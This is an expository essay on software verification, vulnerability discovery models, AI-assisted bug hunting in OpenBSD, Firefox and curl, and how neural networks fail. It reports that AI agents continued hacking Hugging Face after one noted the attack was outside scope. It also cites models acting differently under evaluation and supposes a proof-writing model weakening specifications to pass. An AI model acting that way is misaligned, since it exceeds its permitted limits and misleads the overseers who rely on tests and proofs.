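A proof that this code stays within its buffer is valid under the usual description of a processor, which includes neither the processor's guesses nor the time that each read takes. seL4's maintainers acknowledge that their proof of confidentiality, that one program cannot learn another's secrets without permission, holds only for the channels in their description, which omits timing channels. Their proofs that the kernel behaves as specified, and that programs cannot alter each other's data without permission, do not assume that the description includes every channel.

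Researchers could write a more detailed description that includes the cache, and then prove that a program leaks nothing through it. They would have to know which details matter, and before 2018 few people thought the processor's guesses mattered. seL4's maintainers accept that people will always have to check some assumptions about the physical world by means other than proof. For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory even when the software has been proved correct.

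### The objection from 1979

Before anyone had verified a program of this size, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that the effort was bound to fail. They argued that publishing a proof does little to establish a theorem, because many published proofs are wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem as they read its proof, retell it in their own words, generalise it and use it in other work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody will do this for the verification of a program, which is long, dull and nearly unreadable, so people can only accept it on faith or not at all. They added that real programs change constantly, and that what people want from a program is informal, so translating it into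 a formal specification must be informal too.

The article pleased some working managers. Pomerantz (1979), in *Letter to the Editor*, thanked the journal for explaining why he need not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also wrote to the journal, but he disagreed with the article. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he praised some of its observations but complained that it compared sensible engineers who ignored verification with only the most naive supporters of verification.

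Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, answered the article point by point, partly with an argument that W. D. Maurer had made in 1979. Maurer wrote that programmers trust compilers although nobody reads the machine code compilers produce, and that they could come to trust proof checkers in the same way. By 2009 computers had checked a full proof of the four-colour theorem, for which Kempe's proof had been wrong.

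The argument that nobody could gain confidence from a verification has not held up. Isabelle's proof-checking component is small, and *seL4* estimates that someone who distrusted it could write an independent one in a few hundred lines. Outsiders have also challenged CompCert's proof by testing the compiler for years, and the verified part survived. This testing is a kind of social process, although it examines the program rather than the text of the proof.

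The other two points were better. Changes do take a great deal of work, as the table of changes to seL4 shows, though the team managed them. Maurer conceded that correctness requires both a formal proof that the program meets its specification and an informal judgement that the specification is what people want, and that each is worthless without the other.

### When a machine writes the proof

AI models can now write both programs and proofs. People have to read or test a model's program to find out whether it works, but mistakes in its proofs are far less dangerous because a proof checker rejects invalid ones. A proof that the checker accepts is as good as one written by a professor, provided that it proves the right statement.

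seL4's accounts give an idea of how much this could save. Of the 8 person-years that the team expected a second kernel to cost, 6 were for the proof. If a model wrote all of it for nothing, the labour would fall by three-quarters, and a verified kernel would cost about half the standard estimate for an unverified one. Keeping the proof up to date would become cheaper as well, which would weaken the complaint that programs change too fast to verify.

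The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because the team also discovered its mistakes by writing the proof. For each of the roughly 250 design mistakes, somebody had to decide whether to change the kernel or the specification. A model told to make the proof succeed could weaken the specification because that was easier. It could also write a program that exploits a gap in the specification, as the altered IronFleet server did. People would at least have to approve every change to the specification and read it closely enough to notice what was missing.

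A model can also prove something about a design and then write code that departs from it. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, makes this point in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, which is about the protocol that Verdi uses. Many teams write a formal specification of Raft's core and then program the real system by hand. The result depends on the assumptions of the programmers, whether people or language models, and the specification seldom covers everything the system does. Verdi avoided this problem for its protocol by generating the program from the verified code.

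Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in the verified systems they examined. Eleven were in the unverified connecting code, and only two were in the specifications. They thought that verifying the communication code would have prevented five of the eleven. If proofs took little work, developers could verify that code too. As the verified part of a system grows, a larger share of the remaining faults should be in specifications and in descriptions of hardware.

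How hard the specification is to write depends on what people want to prove. Memory safety needs no new specification because the rule is the same for every program, which is partly why Rust spread where proofs did not. A kernel needs a long specification, but its designers know what it is for. Much of the work of writing a word processor or a web browser is deciding what it should do, and Brooks held that no tool could take that over. A browser's maker could still leave most of its behaviour unspecified and prove that it obeys one rule, such as that a website cannot read the passwords a user has saved for another. Stating even that rule precisely means listing every way one site might get information from another, and until 2018 such a list would almost certainly have left out Spectre.

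## Can the defects be found and fixed until few remain?

Most software now in use is neither written in Rust nor proven correct, and its makers cannot afford to replace it all. They can only look for defects and fix the ones they find. Whether few defects will ever remain depends on how fast programmers add new ones and how fast people find the old ones.

### Defects in and defects out

Suppose programmers add g vulnerabilities a year to a product, and people find each one after τ years on average. If every vulnerability is equally likely to turn up at any moment, people find a share 1/τ of the stock S each year. The stock stops growing when the number found, S/τ, equals the number added, so it settles at S = gτ. If programmers add 100 a year and the average lifetime is 3.75 years, the stock settles at 375. People then find 100 a year for as long as programmers add 100. The search keeps the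 stock from growing by 100 a year, even though the number of finds never falls.

Suppose a new tool makes finding defects ten times faster, so that τ falls to 0.375 years (four and a half months), while programmers still add 100 defects a year.

| Time since the new tool arrived | Stock | Finds per year | Average age of finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 375 | 100 | 3.75 years |
| Just after | 375 | 1,000 | 3.75 years |
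| Six months | 126 | 337 | 3.4 years |
| One year | 61 | 163 | 2.2 years |
| Two years | 39 | 104 | 0.6 years |
| Long run | 37.5 | 100 | 0.375 years |

After t years the stock is 37.5 + 337.5e^(−t/0.375) vulnerabilities, and dividing it by 0.375 gives the number found per year. Almost all the vulnerabilities found during the spike are old, so the maker looks careless even though the product is improving every week. In the long run people again find 100 a year. Finding vulnerabilities faster leaves fewer in the product, but the long-run number found per year falls only if developers add fewer, as Android's developers did by writing new code in Rust. Code written by AI could raise or lower that number.

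The average age of the defects the tool finds falls much more slowly than their number. At first the tool draws on the same stock of old defects as before, so after six months the defects it finds are still 3.4 years old on average, although it finds only a third as many as at the peak.

A repair can also add a vulnerability. If one repair in ten did so, the number of vulnerabilities added each year would settle at 100/(1 − 0.1), or about 111, and the final stock at 42.

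### Fifteen versions of OpenBSD

The lifetime of 3.75 years comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter, followed the system from version 2.3, released in May 1998, through fourteen later versions until November 2005. It combined OpenBSD's own list of vulnerabilities with four public databases and used old source code to work out when each flaw had entered. People reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which had already been in version 2.3. Finding the first half of those 87 took 961 days, about 2.6 years. If people find a fixed share of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, the median lifetime is τ × ln 2, so τ = 2.6/0.693 = 3.75 years.

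The true average is probably longer, because some of the old vulnerabilities were still undiscovered when the study ended, and lifetimes were counted from the release of version 2.3 even for flaws introduced years earlier. The OpenBSD data also did not fit the exponential curve that the stock model assumes, so 3.75 years is only a convenient figure for working examples.

Reports of the original vulnerabilities slowed from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models and found one that fitted, in which the expected number of reports fell from about 19 a year to about 9. Using that model, they estimated that people had found 67.6 per cent of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42. In its usual form, however, the model has no final total because it lets finds continue for ever at a falling rate, so the slowdown is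 better evidence than the estimate of 42. The reports also do not show how many people were looking, or for how long, so some of the slowdown could reflect waning interest.

Old code accounted for most of the reported vulnerabilities mainly because there was so much of it. At least 61 per cent of the lines in the last version had not changed since version 2.3, and 62 per cent of the vulnerabilities dated from then. The amount of code that programmers changed in a version did not reliably predict how many vulnerabilities they added. The correlation was 0.53, which could easily be chance with only eight versions. Version 2.4 had the highest density, 33 vulnerabilities per million lines of new or changed code. It added OpenSSL and other security software, which may have attracted more people looking for vulnerabilities than the rest of the code did.

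Ozment and Schechter were responding to a more pessimistic analysis by Rescorla. His *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) found no clear fall in the rate of discovery in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. He could not rule out a constant rate, which would mean that finding and fixing vulnerabilities had barely reduced the number remaining. When he pooled 1,391 vulnerabilities from many programs, he could fit a curve with an average lifetime of about four years, close to the OpenBSD figure, but he thought the data exaggerated the decline.

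Rescorla concluded that publishing vulnerabilities might do more harm than good, because publication tells attackers about them and many users are slow to install the repair. Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, C_priv the cost of any secret attacks before it, and p the chance that attackers would have found the vulnerability anyway. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub. If C_priv is a tenth of C_pub, p has to exceed 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. If the stock of vulnerabilities is practically inexhaustible, p is close to zero.

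Whelan (2004), in *Paper announcement*, a message to a security mailing list, likened this to a sailor in a leaking ship who stops bailing because the water has not gone down. The comparison suits a product that programmers keep changing, and the stock model gives the same result, with finds steady at 100 a year. But Rescorla had counted the flaws in single releases, which gain no new flaws, so a constant rate there would be a real sign that finding and fixing flaws had little effect. Ozment and Schechter had a better objection, that Rescorla's database did not reliably record when a flaw had entered, while they had traced each one through the source code. Their own estimate had also moved closer to his view. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had used a smaller data set, and according to a note to that paper, the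 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD started to run out later, and more slowly, than first estimated.

On another mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon doubted Rescorla's assumption that the bugs one person finds are unrelated to the bugs others are likely to find, because he had experienced the opposite. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

In 2026, more than 20 years after Rescorla's paper, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. The bug must date from about 1999, early in the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. If vulnerabilities last 3.75 years on average, the chance of one lasting 27 years is e^(−27/3.75), or 1 in 1,300, and their study included only 140 reported vulnerabilities. A single average lifetime is therefore too simple a model, because some vulnerabilities are easy to find and disappear early, while others last for decades until somebody looks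 in a new way.

Years before Mythos found the old bug, the security specialist Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities can be counted like frogs in a pond. The newsletter *Cybersecurity after Mythos* disputes commentators who took the bug as a sign that vulnerabilities are endless. It argues that a thousand bugs of that age would have been such a sign, but Mythos found one. That is fair, but the number found also depends on how long anyone looked.

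### Firefox in April 2026

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that Mythos Preview had found 271 of the April bugs for Firefox 150 and that outsiders reported 41. Mozilla's own staff found the other 111, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third by older methods.

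Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them, 80 moderate and 11 low. It bases these ratings on how the program fails and does not check whether an attacker could exploit the bug. A single high-rated bug is usually not enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox and an attacker needs a second bug to escape it.

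The April figure is about 17 times the monthly average for 2025. If Mozilla had become 17 times faster at finding bugs and stayed that fast, then under the stock model the excess would halve about every two months, leaving about 66 fixes a month by October. The chart Mozilla published two weeks after its first announcement ends in April, so it shows only the rise. Its scans until then had concentrated on selected files and functions, and it acknowledged that it had not yet found all the hidden bugs.

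Nobody knows how many are left, and simple estimates differ widely. At 300 finds a year and a lifetime of 3.75 years, Firefox would have started 2026 with 1,125 vulnerabilities, and the 271 would be a quarter of them. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum, gives a best guess that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together have found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe vulnerabilities in the programs they examined. If the 180 high-rated bugs were 70 to 80 per cent of Firefox's total, only 45 to 77 would remain. The essay mainly argues that most severe vulnerabilities are easy to spot for anyone who reads the right piece of code looking for them, and that nobody had done this for much of the code.

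Experience with the previous model is a reason for caution. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 C++ files of Firefox and found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high, almost a fifth of the number of high-rated vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025. A few weeks later Mythos Preview found 180 more high-rated vulnerabilities in the same browser, so the search that looked impressive in March had left at least that many behind. Part of the increase came from a system Mozilla had built in the meantime to run the models, test their claims and discard duplicates.

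The models also failed at one kind of attack, which is encouraging. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript programs build objects. Mozilla froze the prototypes so that no website can change them in the privileged part of the browser, rather than repairing each case separately. Its logs recorded the models trying this route many times without success. That single design change had closed off a whole family of vulnerabilities, including any not yet discovered.

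### curl from April to November

In April 2026, Mozilla claimed that defects are finite and that defenders could now find them all. On 30 April, Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposed a way to check whether a project is nearing that point. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program that thousands of other programs include as a library. He argued that if tools find nearly everything, they should soon find only recent mistakes, so the age of newly reported vulnerabilities should fall towards zero. In curl, the average and median ages had not started to fall. Neither had the number of bug fixes, though he wondered whether it might rise first. He admitted that one project is very weak evidence.

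The age of vulnerabilities when they are found is a good test, but Stenberg applied it too early for it to fail. *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (Stenberg, 2024) traced all 161 curl vulnerabilities known at the time to the changes that introduced them, and gave their median age as 2,583 days, a little over seven years. That median implies an average lifetime of about 10.2 years. If vulnerabilities were found ten times faster, the average age of those found would fall only to 10.1 years in the first six months. Stenberg's graphs would respond even more slowly because they cover every vulnerability since the project began. The number of vulnerabilities found should change much sooner than their age.

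Curl's rate of security fixes rose. Its total went from 161 in December 2024 to 215 with version 8.22.0 in early September 2026, an average of fewer than three a month. Version 8.23.0 followed six weeks later. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, listed 22 vulnerabilities for it to fix. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, counted 24 at the release and credited itself with 18. By 14 November, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, another 18 were waiting for the next version. Curl was then fixing or preparing to fix about 17 or 18 a month, six or seven times as many as before, with no sign of a fall.

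These finds came after others had searched and found little. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that the first scan with Mythos had found one low-severity problem, and he credited the low count to decades of careful work. According to AISLE's press release, other AI systems had nothing more to report in August, when the company submitted 29 findings, of which the curl project accepted 28. AISLE has an interest in this comparison, but the release quotes Stenberg calling its findings detailed and accurate. A clean scan shows that one tool, used in one way, found nothing more.

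Anthropic reported the most serious of the 22 October vulnerabilities, the only one that Stenberg rated high. Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2* explains that after uploading a file of about 135 KB to a malicious server, curl kept a reference to memory it had already freed. The server could put its own data there and, if it knew the exact layout of the victim's memory, run its code on the victim's machine. The flaw was present from version 8.12.0, which followed the December 2024 release, so it was less than two years old. AISLE, by contrast, had found an authentication flaw that was 25 years old. In terms of the stock model, people were reducing the old stock of vulnerabilities while a carefully run project was still adding serious new ones.

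On 5 November, a few days after curl joined Anthropic's programme for scanning important open-source software, the company sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single message. The scanner rated one medium and 44 low. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports what the maintainers decided about them.

| Verdict of the curl maintainers | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, severity low | 5 | 11% |
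| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong finding was the opposite of the truth, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The other figures are harder to interpret because curl had recently raised its requirements for calling something a vulnerability, so the maintainers might have accepted more of the 45 as vulnerabilities a year before. Ordinary bugs made up 80 per cent of these reports, compared with about 43 per cent of vulnerability reports earlier in 2026. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often described bugs as vulnerabilities. By 18 November the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems.

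None of the 45 was serious, which may mean that few serious vulnerabilities were left for this scanner to find. But curl never had many, so one batch without any cannot establish a trend. Before October, Stenberg had rated only two as high severity since 2021, and Anthropic had found the third just weeks before this scan.

According to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), many new reports about curl describe sequences of options that no real application is likely to use, and there are almost endless combinations for AI models to try. These are still defects, so the number of vulnerabilities remaining in curl depends partly on which of them its maintainers agree to count. Even if the total is endless, only a few may be able to harm a real user.

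### Finding is no longer the slow part

The stock model assumes that makers repair vulnerabilities as soon as anyone finds them. Suppose the maintainers in the example can repair only 200 a year. After the new tool arrives, their backlog of known vulnerabilities grows for about ten months, to about 220. Discoveries then drop below 200 a year, but the backlog takes another two and a half years to clear.

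Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026 because the work had worn them out. Stenberg wrote afterwards that they felt relief within days and got back to work they had neglected. Other projects on whose security teams he served saw no slowdown in reports that month. In October curl began to require researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity, which made up more than 90 per cent of reports, as public issues on GitHub. Stenberg conceded that this gives attackers slightly more time to use these flaws, but he hoped that it would bring in more help. Mozilla had the resources to respond differently, and more than 100 people contributed code to its effort.

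Publishing a repair also brings more reports. Stenberg described many researchers feeding every new batch of curl's repairs to their AI models to look for similar mistakes elsewhere and for gaps in the repairs. Mozilla intends to scan changes as programmers submit them. Vulnerabilities caught at that stage never reach users, so in the model this scanning lowers the number added each year.

### Attackers have the same tools

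*Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes the search for vulnerabilities before 2026 as sparse sampling. Defenders and attackers each examined a small part of the code, so they seldom found the same flaws, and most of the flaws an attacker found stayed usable. AI makes a dense search possible, in which defenders cover nearly all the code and leave attackers very few unrepaired flaws. The essay cites Project Glasswing, in which Mythos Preview found large numbers of old vulnerabilities in software already in use.

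The stock model gives a rough estimate of what attackers would lose. Suppose they find 1 per cent of the stock each year. With a stock of 375, they find nearly four vulnerabilities a year, and each stays usable for an average of 3.75 years before defenders find it too, so attackers have about 14 at any time. If both sides become ten times faster, the stock falls to 37.5. Attackers find 10 per cent of it each year, which is still nearly four, but each stays usable for only four and a half months, so they have one or two at a time. The transition is dangerous because, if attackers get the new tool while the stock is still 375, they find vulnerabilities at a rate of about 37 a year.

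Attackers and defenders who run the same model on the same code probably find many of the same flaws. Stenberg wrote that somebody else would probably have reported the 45 findings if curl had not asked for the scan. A higher chance that both sides find the same flaw raises p in Rescorla's inequality, which also weakens his case against publishing.

The calculation counts a vulnerability as gone once defenders know about it. But a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and many devices, such as factory equipment and household gadgets, get repairs late or never. The essay therefore predicts that defenders will struggle in 2026 and 2027 but gain in the end.

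Attackers had been using few vulnerabilities, according to national figures for 2025. The essay reports that about 48,000 vulnerabilities became public that year and about 4,000 of them were rated critical. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 240 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, or one for every 17 critical ones and one for every 200 overall. The essay says attackers lacked the time to use more, which would change if AI models wrote the exploits. Additions to CISA's catalogue are a better sign of that change than the number of published vulnerabilities, which rises whenever defenders search harder, but they also miss attacks that nobody has noticed.

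Writing exploits was still hard for the models in March. Ben Asher and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn the vulnerabilities they had reported to Mozilla into working attacks on Firefox. It succeeded for two after several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, and both attacks worked only on a test version without the sandbox. According to the essay, Mythos Preview is a large step forward from models that mostly failed against real targets.

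### What hours of testing can show

The number of defects found always depends on how hard people looked. Reliability engineers avoid this problem by asking instead how often the program will fail in use, and they have two simple results that require very little information about the program.

In 1996, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield published an upper bound on a program's expected failure rate after T hours of use. Suppose that a program starts with N faults, that each makes it fail at random moments in ordinary use, and that programmers repair a fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes λ failures per hour has a chance of e^(−λT) of causing none in T hours, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after T hours is λe^(−λT). This is small when λ is large, because the fault has almost certainly been repaired, and when λ is small, because the fault rarely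 causes a failure. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λT)e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. The contribution then reaches its maximum of 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, so the expected failure rate from all N faults is at most N/(eT).

At the defect density of Microsoft's released products, a 10 MLOC program would have an estimated 5,000 residual defects. After 10 million hours of use, the bound on its failure rate is 5,000/(2.718 × 10,000,000), or one failure in about 5,400 hours. The bound holds whatever the failure rates of the individual defects are, but it depends on N, the number of residual defects, and estimates of N for a program of that size ran from 24 to 250,000. The bound is also an average over programs of this kind, so a particular program can do worse.

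The other result, the rule of three, does not need N. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it runs for T hours without failure with probability e^(−λT). This probability falls to 5 per cent when λT = ln 20, or about 3. After T hours without a failure, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/T per hour. For example, after 3,000 hours without a failure, the rate is probably below one per 1,000 hours.

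Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA used reasoning of this kind in 1993 to argue that nobody can establish the reliability of the most critical software by testing it. The usual requirement for the systems that keep an airliner in the air is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years. The test would still take 34 years on 10,000 computers running side by side, and the testers would have to start again after any change to the program.

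All of this assumes that test inputs resemble the inputs in use, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs like those in the test. One of the Firefox bugs required a table with more than 65,535 rows, enough to overflow the 16 bits that the browser set aside for a number. Fuzzers, which feed software random or slightly altered inputs, had missed it for years. Ordinary web pages contain no such tables, so the fault's λ is practically zero in everyday browsing, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time.

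Long use can make a program very reliable and leave it almost as vulnerable as before. Suppose each of the 5,000 defects causes a failure once in a billion hours of ordinary use. After 10 million hours, programmers have found and repaired about 50. The program fails only once in about 200,000 hours, but 4,950 defects remain. Testing removes the faults that ordinary users are likely to meet, but an attacker can look for the rarer ones that are left.

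The rule of three does not help even if the testers are attackers themselves. If a team of experts tries to break into a system for 3,000 hours and fails, the rule gives a rate below one break-in per 1,000 hours, but only for the same people using the same methods. It gives no bound for a team with a new method, and curl's maintainers saw in 2026 how much a new tool can find where others had stopped. A claim that covers inputs picked by an adversary has to hold for every possible input, as the proof of seL4 does, and even then it covers only what somebody thought to put in the specification.

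## What corresponds to a defect in a trained neural network?

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. To label a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph, the network starts with 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. It multiplies them by weights, adds up the products in many combinations, sets negative sums to zero, and repeats this through several layers. The last layer gives a score for each label, such as cat or truck, and the network picks the label with the highest score.

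The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds labelled photographs through the network, measures how wrong the scores are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions of these steps, the network labels most photographs correctly, although nobody chose any of its weights. A language model learns from text in much the same way. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token.

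The code that does the multiplying is an ordinary program. It can contain a buffer overflow like the one in `store`, and programmers can find and repair such a defect by the usual methods. But when the network labels a cat as a truck, this code has worked correctly and the mistake comes from the weights.

### Wrong numbers, right answers

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network so simple that they could work out what its weights should be. Each input was a point with 500 coordinates on one of two concentric spheres, and the network had to classify it as on the inner sphere, of radius 1, or the outer one, of radius 1.3. With the axes suitably rotated, the network's calculation amounts to multiplying the square of each coordinate by its own learned number, adding up the results, and answering "outer"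 if the total is above 1.

The network is always right if all 500 learned numbers lie between 0.59 and 1. The squared coordinates of an inner point add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the learned numbers and cannot exceed 1 if none of them does. The squared coordinates of an outer point add up to 1.69, so the total reaches 1 if every learned number is at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59.

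After training on a million examples, 325 of the 500 numbers were outside this range. The network still made no mistake on 20 million random points, and the researchers estimated its true error rate at about 1 in 10²⁰. (A caption in the same paper gives 394 wrong numbers and an error rate of 1 in 10¹¹.)

Suppose, for example, that 250 of the numbers are 1.2 and the other 250 are 0.4, so that all 500 are wrong. The squared coordinates of a random point on the inner sphere divide almost equally between the two groups, so the weighted total is about 0.8 and the network gives the right answer. It is wrong only if the first group holds more than three-quarters of the sum of squares, which happens for about one random point in 10¹⁷. But an attacker can cause an error by moving a typical point by 0.26, while two random points on the inner sphere are usually about 1.41 apart.

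Correcting one number would not repair this network, because the fault lies in the combination and any single change makes almost no difference. Even so, this network is unusually easy to diagnose. In a language model with billions of weights, nobody knows the right value of any of them, so a failure has no equivalent of a faulty line of code to correct.

Developers instead repair a network by training it further, which can change its other behaviour. Gilmer and colleagues started their network from 500 correct numbers and kept training it. The average error score on new points kept falling at the expense of rare points. The worst case rapidly got worse, and within 1,000 steps they could find mistakes. More data helped, and a network trained on 50 million examples, each seen only once, ended with all 500 numbers correct.

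Programmers can also introduce defects when they fix code, but a programmer who adds a length check to `store` can list the functions that call it and read them. Training a language model to refuse a dangerous request changes weights that also contribute to its answers about cooking and tax, and the developer can find out what else has changed only by testing the model.

### The missing specification

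Nobody can write down which arrangements of 3,072 pixel values show a cat, so people train a network on labelled photographs. The photographs are a partial specification that covers a tiny share of the possible inputs.

People also disagree about what the right behaviour is for a language model. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values are not a single fixed target. People have to decide whose values count, find out what those people want and what an action will lead to, and keep up as the answers change, partly under the influence of AI itself. In one of Großmann's examples, researchers tried to remove stereotypes from a system that represents words as numbers. They removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". That is a sensible choice, but people had to make it because no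 data could have settled it.

Training therefore aims at a stand-in, such as people's ratings of sample answers. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues optimised a model increasingly hard against such a stand-in. The quality they cared about first improved and then declined.

Programs and networks differ partly in degree, since a program's intended behavior can also be hard to specify fully. IronFleet's verified server had an incomplete specification, and the makers of a word processor must decide a great deal about how it should behave. Some rules for AI systems are easy to state, for example that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may take only actions from an approved list. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow targets like this under restricted conditions.

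An unclear target does not explain every failure. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, one of them wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that they should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Großmann takes the quotation from an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A clearer statement of the scope would probably not have stopped this agent, which had already described the limit correctly.

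### A rate in place of a count

Defects per KLOC has no counterpart for a network's weights. Counting defects per weight would be misleading, since large networks usually make fewer mistakes than small ones, whereas large programs contain more defects. Counting the inputs on which a network fails does not work either, because a photograph it gets wrong has countless slight variants that it also gets wrong.

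The nearest equivalent is a failure rate per input, the share of inputs from a stated source on which the network's output is unacceptable. This is closer to the failures per hour used in reliability engineering than to defect density. By the rule of three, if the network makes no mistakes on 20 million inputs drawn at random from that source, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 6.7 million.

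A failure rate means little unless we know where the inputs came from. A model that fails on one in a million ordinary questions may fail on half the questions that a determined attacker writes. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Großmann cites a 2026 finding by Deckenbach and colleagues that models refuse harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after training on texts that describe how such evaluations work. A low failure rate on those benchmarks would make such a model look safer than it is.

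Even a very low failure rate can produce many failures. If a language model fails on one query in a million and people send it a billion queries a day, it fails 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year. This may be tolerable if the failures are wrong dates, but not if they are help with a weapon. Reducing the failures to one a day would require a rate of one in a billion, and showing that rate by testing would take 3 billion queries without a failure. A person or program would have to judge each answer, and wrongly flagging one good answer in a million would produce 3,000 false alarms. Großmann adds that a single failure can spread if a system copies itself or influences others, so counting failures may underestimate the damage.

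A developer can try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A language model picks its words at random according to the probabilities it calculates, so the same query may produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The developer can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model instead of waiting for the answer to appear. Suppose that a test of 10,000 queries gives these results:

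| Probability of the harmful answer | Queries above it, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

Suppose the most dangerous of these queries has a probability only a little above 1 in 10,000 of producing a harmful answer. If the developer asked each query once, the chance of seeing even one harmful answer would be a few hundredths of 1 per cent. But in the table, each hundredfold rise in probability leaves a tenth as many queries. If that pattern continues, one query in 100,000 has a probability above 1 in 100, and one in a million produces the harmful answer nearly every time. The average failure rate across all queries would then be roughly two in a million, or 2,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day.

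Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a method along these lines in 2025. It depends on the pattern continuing beyond the queries tested, as engineers assume when they estimate a thousand-year flood from a century of records. The developer also has to specify the harmful answer beforehand, and the test queries have to resemble the ones people will send, a condition that fails when an attacker writes the queries.

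### Why a rare mistake can be close by

In the synthetic sphere example, mistakes were extremely rare, yet almost every point was close to one. The same happens with photographs. A network that correctly labels an ox may label it a traffic light after a small change to the pixels, and researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, on their spheres, the closeness of mistakes to most points follows from the geometry for any network.

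A network's error set is the part of the inner sphere that it gets wrong. The isoperimetric inequality shows that no error set of a given size is farther from the rest of the sphere than a cap around a pole. On a globe, a cap covering 1 per cent of the surface is far from most places, but in 500 dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. A random point is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, above or below the equator, and a cap that holds 1 per cent of the surface starts at a height of only about 0.10, so a short step from almost any point leads into the cap.

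The average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and μ is the share of points that are mistakes. Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share μ of a normal distribution lies.

| Share of mistakes | Distance in 500 dimensions | Distance in 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
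| 1 in 10 | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.067 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.086 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.284 | 0.115 |

Doubling the distance from 0.104 to 0.208 requires making mistakes about 6,000 times rarer. Reducing the failure rate therefore protects ordinary users much more than it hinders an attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on samples of different sizes, and the average distance to a mistake was always close to this limit, the largest possible for the network's error rate. They also trained a network on 50 million points and saw no mistakes in 20 million tests. When they searched outwards from random points on the inner sphere, they found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

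The theorem applies only to a classifier that makes mistakes. A program that measured a point's distance from the centre and answered "outer" above 1.15 would not make any, and neither did the network trained on fresh examples. Below 100 dimensions the search found no mistakes, though this does not prove that there were none.

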